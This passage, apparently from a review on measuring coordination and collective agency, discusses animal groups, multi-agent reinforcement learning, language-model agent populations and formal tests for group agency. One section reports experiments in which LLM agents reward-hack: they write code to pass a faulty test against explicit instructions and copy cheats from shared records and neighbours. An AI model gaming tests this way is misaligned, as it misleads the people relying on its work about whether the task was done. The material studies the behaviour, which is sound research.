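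Flack calls her wider subject collective computation. According to *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), she thinks the key is the connection between fine-grained and coarse-grained descriptions. Her main example in macaques is social power. A macaque concedes to another by silently baring its teeth, and the signals an animal receives from the rest of the group show how much the group agrees that it could win a fight. Powerful animals can then break up fights at little risk. Power is therefore a macro variable that the monkeys themselves use, unlike the centre of mass for the ayu, which an investigator chose.

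In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006), Flack and colleagues also tested what this policing does by temporarily removing the few males that did most of it. The remaining monkeys' networks of play and grooming became smaller and less diverse.

Honeybees are an even clearer case. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect cavities and dance to advertise good ones. Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms five nest boxes, one larger and better than the others, and four of five swarms chose it. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley and colleagues offered two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Scouts that had visited one box gave most of the stop signals, short buzzes delivered with a head-butt, received by scouts dancing for the other.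 Their model showed how these signals keep a swarm from getting stuck between two equally good sites.

In *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* (2015), Gelblum and colleagues studied ants that carry large loads home together. Most carriers pull in the direction the load is already moving. An ant that has just joined knows the direction of the nest and briefly steers the load before its influence fades. The researchers could track the load to see whether each correction worked, and could vary the load's size to change the task.

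These studies had a known function, something to manipulate and an outcome to measure, all of which a score lacks. Measuring an outcome can also correct a plausible explanation. Many researchers expect groups near a critical point to respond best to threats, and LPT Toulouse (2025) reports that stressed fish in large schools adjust their interactions to move closer to one. Klamser and Romanczuk (2021), in *Collective predator evasion*, simulated schools under attack and found that they did best near criticality. However, this was because of the school's spatial arrangement, not a better response to the predator, so a measure of criticality alone would have supported the wrong explanation.

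### Lessons for groups of AI agents

AI groups usually have a function from the start, because somebody gave them a task. In the guessing game, investigators can judge a group's performance by counting the rounds it needs, without using any emergence measure. They can then test whether a manipulation that lowers the emergence score also makes the group slower.

That kind of experiment is easier with software than with bees. Seeley and colleagues could see which scouts sent stop signals, but they couldn't rerun the same swarm without those signals. With a team of language models, an experimenter can restore a saved state, delete every objection sent between agents, and rerun the discussion many times. If the team then gets stuck between two plans, that is good evidence that objections help it decide.

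With complete logs, an investigator can also do what Crosato and colleagues did with turns, picking a visible event, such as a team abandoning a plan, and checking which agents changed course first. The log should include files, tool outputs and anything else that several agents read, and record when each agent read them, since agents that respond to the same source at different times may look synergistic.

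The ayu coding problem also applies to AI agents. If an investigator labels two agents as "agreeing" whenever their messages are similar, neither can receive the label without the other, so their labels will be dependent even if the agents have never exchanged a message. Applying the same coding to agents from separate games would reveal this dependence. Copies of one model are also likely to duplicate one another's information, as the rigid flock did. The investigator should therefore report Ψ at every order of correction and say whether the ranking of groups changes between orders.

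Repeated runs of one team can give a precise score for that team, but generalising to other teams requires different models, prompts and tasks. A hundred runs of one team all sample the same models and prompts, whereas the six schools of ayu in the fish studies were different sets of animals.

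## Coordination measured in groups of learning agents and language models

Groups of AI agents usually have a task, so researchers can compare an emergence score with how well the group did. Some of the studies below measure coupling, which is how much one agent's behaviour depends on another's, and others measure performance. None directly tests whether the group acts as a single agent (unity), although some of their results are relevant to that question.

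### One guessing game, three prompts

Riedl began with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents at different temperatures. Each extra member cut the odds of winning the guessing game by about 8%. For the main experiment he chose ten agents, which looked like the hardest setting, and a temperature of 1. He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt gave the rules and told the agent to use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
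- The persona prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who loves classical music. Each group received ten of 20 biographies.
- The think-about-others prompt kept the biography and told the agent, as "a secondary approach", to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

All three prompts recommend binary search, the strategy that gets identical agents stuck. The third prompt also includes everything in the second, so the experiment does not test the effect of thinking about others without personas.

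Besides Ψ for the group's error and the median pairwise synergy, Riedl measured how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the next error V′, and how much of that the best pair among them misses:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xₖ;V′)

G₃ = I₃ − (the same information for the most informative pair).

A group's score is the median over all 120 possible triplets. A separate statistical model tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or adjusted their guesses at different speeds.

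### A faint signal in many groups

Only 21 of the 600 individual groups (about 3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05 on Ψ, fewer than the roughly 30 expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both figures can be right, because Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so many slightly low values can outweigh a shortage of very low ones. If no group had synergy, the geometric mean of the p-values would be about 0.37. A combined result of 10⁻¹⁶ from 600 groups requires a geometric mean of about 0.25. The evidence therefore most likely reflects a weak tendency across many groups, and it doesn't identify any particular group as emergent. The tendency may not come from interaction, since Riedl's block shuffle also disrupts each agent's own habits.

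The scores also rank the three prompts differently. The p-values in the table come from tests of whether a score exceeds its shuffled baseline across the 200 groups.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information, I₃ (p-value) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
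| Triplet gain over the best pair, G₃ | slightly positive (p = 0.026) | about zero | about zero |

The evidence from Ψ was strongest with the plain prompt, where triplets of agents did not predict the group's error. The information from triplets rose only when agents thought about others, and even then all of it came from the best pair. Riedl's explanation is that the agents see only the shared feedback, so they all adjust to the group's total and become aligned with one another.

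This fits the formulas, because duplicated information lowers Ψ and can raise I₃. It also fits *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, where redundancy grew with coupling strength in both pairs and larger groups of simulated walkers. But it means that high Ψ and high I₃ cannot both indicate the same kind of coordination.

I₃ is weak evidence of teamwork. Identical searchers that swing between too low and too high every round never win, yet they have an I₃ of 1 bit and a G₃ of zero. Riedl's correction, which shuffles the record in two-round blocks, would reduce their I₃ to zero, because the blocks would all be the same and shuffling them would change nothing. Riedl describes the plain groups as chaotic because their corrected I₃ was near zero, but a group that swings with perfect regularity would get that score too.

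The choice of baseline can reverse the result. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins and removed each agent's linear trend, pairwise synergy was significant with the plain prompt (p = 0.0004) and the persona prompt (p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶), but not with the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.991). When he instead used his baseline of simulated binary searchers, synergy was significant only with the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.025). He prefers the second baseline, which he considers stricter. That is reasonable, since the prompts asked for binary search, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many analyses is weak evidence that this prompt alone produces real complementarity.

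The evidence for roles is more direct. Agents with personas more often settled into guessing consistently high or low, and did so more often still when they also thought about the other agents. Neither the particular personas nor their diversity within a group detectably affected success or synergy. Riedl concludes that having some persona on which to base a distinct role matters more than which persona it is.

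### Synergy and success

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl also tested whether synergy helped among groups given the same prompt. Because a game ends when the group wins, failing groups play longer and have more time to develop complicated patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. He therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, and reweighted the data because about 23% of the groups had finished before then.

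The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success, with a coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014), but neither did by itself. Riedl interprets this to mean that each amplifies the benefit of the other by 27%, because e^0.24 is 1.27. This fits the sensible idea that team members need both a shared aim and different contributions. Riedl and Rosas later made the stronger claim that performance improves only when both synergy and redundancy are present.

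One regression is not enough evidence for that "only". Ten rounds contain nine transitions, too few to estimate synergy precisely in any single group. A further analysis estimated that the think-about-others prompt improved performance by raising synergy, but the confidence interval for this effect reached zero (p = 0.053). Over complete games, groups given that prompt were also the least likely to show significant synergy. The interaction is worth testing in new groups, ideally with the analysis fixed in advance.

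### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups for each model and prompt. The p-values below combine all the groups for a model.

| Model | Success: plain / persona / think about others | Ψ | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 1.000 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 0.662 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
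| Qwen3 | 51% / 71% / 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |

Triplet information did not consistently indicate success across models. Llama 3.1 8B had significant triplet information and nearly always lost, while Qwen3 had none and usually won. Thinking about others didn't reliably help either, as groups with personas alone won more often in three of the four models.

Qwen3 also needed a different prompt. Its agents reasoned in circles when, for example, 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses in between. To prevent this, Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. That instruction makes agents more persistent, and persistence alone can produce synergy under the redundancy functions he used. The instruction may therefore have contributed to Qwen3's pairwise synergy, which was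 the strongest of the four models.

Riedl's scores measure joint structure, and his success rates measure performance. Neither establishes coupling, because he did not intervene on individual guesses.

### Agents trained by trial and error

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have used coupling as a training signal as well as a measurement. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for influencing one another. If agent A takes action a in situation s, its reward for influencing B is

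Σ p(b|a,s) log₂[ p(b|a,s) / p(b|s) ],

summed over B's possible actions b. To get p(b|s), the program replaces A's action with others that A might have taken and averages B's responses. The reward is therefore an intervention on B's decision rule, and its long-run average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

The influence reward is largest for unusual actions. Suppose A plays high nine times in ten, and B copies A's move nine times in ten. A's reward is 0.04 bits when it plays high and 1.79 bits when it plays low, or 0.211 bits on average. One of the trained agents used a strategy of this kind in an apple-collecting game. It stood still unless it was going for an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside the neighbour's view. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups without it. Jaques and colleagues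 caution that an agent can also influence others in uncooperative ways, so the reward measures coupling, and whether it improves performance depends on the game.

More recent work tries to find out what kind of coupling training has produced. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined trained agents in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. They used two conditional mutual informations:

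- Action–action coupling is the information between two agents' simultaneous actions, given what both currently observe.
- Directed action information is what one agent's past reveals about another's next action, given the other's own past, averaged over an episode.

Two agents that learned a fixed convention together, such as swapping sides every tenth step, can score high on the first measure without ever reacting to each other. The second measure comes closer to capturing a response, although a hidden common signal can still raise it. In one task, where an agent that knew the goal had to guide a partner using a narrow message channel, one agent's past accounted for more than 15% of the uncertainty left in the other's actions. It accounted for much less in a similar task where a wider channel kept the goal information always available.

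Tessera and colleagues found that coordination across the benchmarks often relied on simultaneous coupling between agents rather than influence over time. Memory improved performance in only 43% of the scenarios. A high score on a cooperative benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the agents have learned to respond to their partners.

Other proposals measure performance more directly. *Coordination Matters* (2026) recommends separate measures of interference between agents, joint task completion, division of labour and wasted effort, without combining them into one score. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots how often all agents reach their goals against a stability index. The index divides the variance of the agents' prediction errors by the largest variance in any condition, then subtracts the result from one. Adding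 a condition with a much larger variance would therefore make all the others look more stable.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much agents disagree about the reward they can expect. Each agent estimates the reward from its best action, and the measure adds up the differences between every pair of estimates. Three agents with estimates of 10, 9 and 4 have a total gap of 1 + 6 + 5 = 12. A gap above a chosen threshold marks a situation where the agents may fail to coordinate. Well-coordinated agents could also have a large gap if they see different parts of the world.

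*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence rose along with long-term reward, but not short-term reward, as agents learned. The paper measured emergence within single agents, so the result doesn't show whether an emergent group performs better.

### Changing the number of agents

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents playing a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population, yet populations nearly always settled on one word.

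An agent with this memory has only 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's word probabilities in every state and simulated populations from the resulting table, after checking the simulations against directly generated choices. Populations could strengthen the agents' initial preference, reverse it, or develop a preference when the agents started neutral. Single agents of all four models had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

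The outcome was more certain in larger groups. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and essentially always in groups of 1,000. Llama's initial preference for "straight" over "gay" reversed only in groups of six or more. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

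This is strong evidence of coupling, because the agents affect each other only through the words they exchange, but it isn't evidence that the group has preferences of its own. "Individual preference" here means an agent's first choice, before it has any memories, and how the agent responds to memories is also an individual property. For large populations, Flint and colleagues derived equations from those individual responses alone, and the equations predicted which word the population would adopt.

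Adding agents can reduce performance. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing exam questions. With the larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew. The pattern remained when they padded the conversations to equal length to rule out long transcripts as the cause. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. But each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so these are 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The best group size could easily change with another set of questions.

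Having many more agents did not help on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks there through accounts that looked like ordinary agents. They counted the community as collectively intelligent only if it beat its best member. On 2,158 very hard exam questions, two models that MoltBook's agents commonly use scored 7.0% and 15.7% working alone. Only 0.14% of the discussions reached the right answer, mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments.

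The simpler tasks also went mostly unanswered:

- On 103 school-level maths problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments, 93 posts got no reply. Twelve replies attempted a solution, and 11 of them were correct.
- On 50 posts that asked agents to continue a count, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others gave the next number properly.

The hard questions test performance, and the counting posts test whether agents respond to one another. Mostly they did not, so MoltBook's agents are more like separate posters than a group. Comparing MoltBook with single models on the hard questions is slightly unfair to MoltBook, because the single models had to answer and its agents could ignore the question. Among the 35 exam questions that attracted comments, three discussions reached the right answer, compared with five and seven for the single models. These numbers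 are too small to rank them. Without any help, GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 correctly in one run and three in another. That difference is as large as its improvement after reading the discussions.

### A coupling score and its audit

*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) proposes a ratio for measuring coupling between agents. For each agent, it measures how far the distribution of answers is from uniform, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The coupling score is the average divergence for communicating agents divided by the average for a baseline of isolated agents. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that communication changed nothing.

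In simulations, agents that worked with images scored about 1.40 and agents that worked with text about 0.84. When Liu switched off the one piece of code that treated images differently, the image score dropped to 0.87 and the text score stayed the same. With that code switched on, even image agents that never communicated scored about 1.5, so the apparent coupling came from the simulator's treatment of images.

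Liu also tested real models. GPT-4o-mini agents looking at images scored 1.72, which Liu interprets as genuine coupling. The simulation gives good reason to doubt this. The baseline was isolated agents working with text, so the score may only mean that images make each agent's answers less uniform. The right comparison would be isolated agents looking at the same images.

The text results have a simpler explanation too. At every third step in these tests, a program moved each agent's answer distribution 30% of the way towards the group's average, and the agents exchanged no messages. This averaging cannot increase the mean distance from uniform, and it has no effect if the agents are identical. We would therefore expect a score near 1 with identical prompts and below 1 with different personas. Liu found scores of 1.00 and 0.88, respectively, for DeepSeek-Chat.

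The most useful part of the paper is its audit, in which Liu lists four versions of the score and marks the claims behind three as unverified. In one, connected agents did not differ detectably from unconnected ones (p = 0.59). In another, the published effect of memory ranged from 0 to about 15 across versions of the experiment. An earlier text result of 3.3 came from five repetitions and disappeared with more repetitions.

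### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents that share files or code can copy each other. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents settled into roles such as gathering supplies and making tools. Nineteen minutes in, one warned the others about a quirk in their crafting software. All four agents later included a function with a fix for it in their programs, 655 programs in total. The team performed well, and the fix probably spread by copying, but a single run without a comparison cannot rule out that some agents would have found it themselves.

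*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at specific tests, and to report any task that could not be completed. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

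Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents shown that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not shown the sentence. The higher rate in teams was therefore not a group effect, but comparing only teams with individuals would not have revealed this.

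Vaid changed only the record, so any difference in cheating was caused by seeing a cheat. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. If half the agents see a cheat and half don't, the mutual information between seeing one and cheating is 0.27 bits for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.49 bits for GPT-4.1. The record influenced GPT-5.6 Luna less, even though it cheated more, because it often cheated without an example. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the record had no measurable influence on whether it cheated.

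Copying also depended on what the record included about the cheat. It fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Agents therefore seem to learn from the record both how to cheat and whether cheating is allowed.

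Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This contrast alone is weaker evidence than the edited records, because neighbours may cheat partly in response to seeing the same failures. Seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%.

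These experiments are stronger evidence of coupling than any emergence score in this section, but they give little support to unity. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This suggests copying of a visible example more than a network-wide goal of passing tests by any means, unless the second problem was harder to cheat on. There was a similar limit in smaller experiments. In a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

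## Comparing agent-level and component-level models

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a direct test of collective agency. An agent-level model predicts a group's behaviour by treating the group as one decision-maker with a goal, while a component-level model predicts it from the members and their interactions. If the agent-level model predicts better, or about as well with much less computation, that is a reason to describe the group as an agent.

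### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation for a single system. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done to its next action. An agent is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer gives each family of explanations a prior probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule:

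P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agents) / [P(actions | agents) + P(actions | devices)].

Each probability on the right is an average over the whole family. A family that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability over many possibilities, so it assigns little to the behaviour that occurs.

Newton's laws describe a thrown stone better than "it wants to reach the ground" does, because that goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is mechanically a huge list of numbers, but the agent-level description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

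Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle chooses each move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. In the agent models, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives their results in bits, calculated as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that each family of models gave to the whole path. A lower value means that the family predicted the path better.

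| Behaviour | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. The triangle that switched balloons was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change. With one fixed goal, the agent description needed 132.9 bits, more than the device description. An agent-level model can therefore fail just because the investigator left out the right kind of goal.

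The method gave the random path a 92% probability of being a device. But encoding the path with an equal chance for each of the four moves would take 200 bits, fewer than either family needs. The method only ranks the explanations it is given, so a test on a group should include a model with neither goals nor rules.

### What an agent-level model can gain

An investigator can also explicitly penalize each model for its complexity. The total description length is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to record the decisions using its predictions. Suppose a group repeatedly chooses among four options, so listing its decisions outright takes 2 bits each. A component-level model needs 40 bits plus 0.9 bits per decision, and an agent-level model needs 60 bits plus 0.7 bits per decision.

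| Decisions | Component-level model (bits) | Agent-level model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 + 72 = 112 | 60 + 56 = 116 |
| 100 | 40 + 90 = 130 | 60 + 70 = 130 |
| 200 | 40 + 180 = 220 | 60 + 140 = 200 |

The agent-level model predicts each decision better, but it is 20 bits longer, and its better predictions take 100 decisions to offset that length. If each bit of model length halves a model's prior probability, the odds are 16 to 1 for the component-level model at 80 decisions, where the difference is 4 bits, and about a million to 1 for the agent-level model at 200 decisions, where the difference is 20 bits.

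However, this component-level model must be incomplete. An agent-level model cannot on average predict better than a complete model of how every member responds, just as a macro variable cannot carry more information than the complete micro state. If a complete model required 400 bits plus 0.6 bits per decision, it would use fewer bits in total than the agent-level model after 3,400 decisions.

Orseau and colleagues similarly point out that if any program can count as a device, one such program is an interpreter that works out the best actions for a given goal. The shortest description of an agent as a device is therefore at most as long as the description of its goal plus the interpreter.

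The advantages of an agent-level model are therefore that it can be shorter or quicker to run, and that it can do better when there is too little data to estimate how each member behaves. It can also carry over to new conditions, because a goal can be used to predict behavior in situations where nobody has yet observed the members.

The comparison also depends on what the investigator already has. If a component-level model of ten chatbots must include billions of network weights, almost any agent-level model will be shorter. An investigator who can query the chatbots should treat the weights as background knowledge and count only the prompts and the connections between the chatbots toward the model's length.

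Component-level models of language-model groups can be very accurate. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They first asked single agents the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts k and number of sharing contacts m. This gave the probability f(m,k) that a single agent would share the post.

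An agent decides again whenever another contact shares. If the probability of sharing, f, is 0.2 with one sharing contact and 0.5 with two, the probability that an agent who ends up with two has shared is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Simulations built from these measurements closely matched the full populations, including the points at which a post suddenly reached most agents. Baumann and Starnini expected this, because their agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k.

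A cruder model that averaged responses over all values of k often failed. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts were sharing it, but when 20 of 100 were, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On the sparsest network, a post about gun rights spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, which the averaged model did not predict. Someone who knew only the averaged model might conclude that the population was trying to spread the post. An agent-level model should therefore be tested against the best component-level model available.

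### Groups as single planners

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) applied Bayesian comparison to groups. In its game, three hunters move around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, but at least two hunters have to reach it together, and they split the reward.

In Shum and colleagues' team model, each hunter plays its part in a plan made by an imaginary "team-agent" that controls all the team's members and maximises their total reward. In the individual model, each hunter maximises its own reward, given how it expects the others to act. The observer compares all the ways of dividing the hunters into teams. If a move has probability 0.9 under a team plan and 0.3 under individual plans, seeing that move triples the odds that the hunters are acting as a team.

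Across nine scenes, the method identified teams of three, teams of two and hunters working alone, often after one move. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one of them went for a hare, and the inference reversed. The experiment measured success by agreement with 37 human observers, so it shows that the method captures human intuitions about teams, but those intuitions could be wrong about groups of programs.

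The computation this method needs also grows quickly with the number of hunters. Each hunter has five possible moves, so three hunters have 125 joint moves at each step and ten have almost 10 million.

### Adapting when the world changes

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' approach considers only what a system actually does. It could therefore treat a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent trying to reduce the flow. The approach also provides little evidence about agency when there are few possible behaviours, because the description of a single yes/no decision is already about as short as it can be.

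"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left the other 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this, it should switch to going left. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not move if the pipe got wider.

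Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently, provided it had a chance to learn about the change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count most programs trained by reinforcement learning as agents only when the training process is included, because training would adapt to a new environment but the finished program usually would not.

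A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour when it reads in a message that the rules are different. Whether that counts as adapting is one of the choices of frame that Abel and colleagues describe.

### When a simpler game is a faithful one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends this causal approach to groups. It starts from causal games, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is the decision-maker's policy, which can depend on other mechanisms, as the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese usually is.

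A rationality relation specifies, for every setting of the other mechanisms, which policies a rational decision-maker with a given utility could adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, which allows only policies that maximize expected utility given everyone else's policies. A decision-maker counts as an agent if it always adopts one of the allowed policies.

That definition is too easy to satisfy. If all outcomes have the same utility, every policy is a best response, so everything counts as an agent. A non-trivial agent must also respond differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

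To find collective agents, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed game that includes every member with a simpler game in which one decision-maker can stand for several. One map translates outcomes of the detailed game into outcomes of the simple one. Another translates interventions on mechanisms. The simple game is a *mechanized abstraction* of the detailed game if these two procedures always give the same distribution of outcomes:

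- intervene in the detailed game, then translate the outcome
- translate the intervention, then run the simple game.

The abstraction is strong if the detailed game can also carry out every mechanism setting possible in the simple game. The group is a collective agent if the decision-maker that represents it is an agent in the simple game.

#### The actor and the critic

In an actor–critic learning program, the critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward itself, and a standard test on the diagram suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. Yet the program as a whole seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a diagram with a single agent might also describe the program, but Jørgensen and colleagues say no argument was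 given for this suggestion.

Suppose action 0 leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7, and only the good state gives a reward of 1. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, the critic's predictions change to match and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent maximising reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for every setting of the probabilities and rewards in a one-step problem, so the single-agent game is a strong abstraction.

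The proof assumes that the critic always becomes perfectly accurate. The simple game has no variable for the critic, so it cannot represent someone tampering with the critic. The detailed game can, and it predicts that if an attacker makes the critic output 0.9 for action 0 regardless of the true value, the actor will take that action even when it usually brings no reward.

#### Shared goals and fixed rules

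Two agents with the same goal don't necessarily act as one agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each player expects the other to choose 0, then 0 is the best response, so the pair can settle on the 1-point outcome. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1, so the single-agent game is not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each player chooses as though the other will respond to its choice. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another.

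Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction if no member's policy responds to changes in other mechanisms and the simple game keeps all the distinctions among the group's inputs.

The condition on inputs is necessary because merging different inputs can make a group with fixed rules appear to adapt. Suppose a group always runs from fire alarms and ignores car alarms. If the simple game records both as "alarm" and fires become more common, the group seems to have become more cautious.

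Whether the theorem applies to language models depends on what counts as a policy. If a policy is how a model responds to its entire conversation, it stays fixed as long as the weights do, and the theorem excludes any team whose inputs the simple game records in full. If a policy is instead how the model plays one game, a model that remembers earlier games can change its policy between games, and the theorem doesn't apply.

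### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested an approximate version of their theory in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. Interventions such as taxes or campaigns reduce a for individual citizens. The detailed model calculates the resulting equilibrium between all the citizens.

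The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². At equilibrium, country c then pollutes

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q, where α_c = A/B and δ_c = D/B for that country.

For two of the three voting rules, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated δ_c from interventions on other countries' citizens. They then trained a neural network to convert interventions on all 1,000 citizens into the five values of α. They compared the results with a baseline that always predicts the outcome that occurs without any intervention. Errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

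| Voting rule | How a country decides | Agent-level error | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Payments make honest voting best, and the country maximises its citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The country takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

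The result for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting is mostly a check on the method. The citizens' utilities add up to exactly the form that the simple model assumes, so the countries are agents by construction and the remaining error comes from training. The result for median voting is more informative because median voting doesn't guarantee that form.

Even so, the 88.6% is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. The baseline doesn't use the interventions, so a network that predicted pollution directly from them, without any agents, might have done as well.

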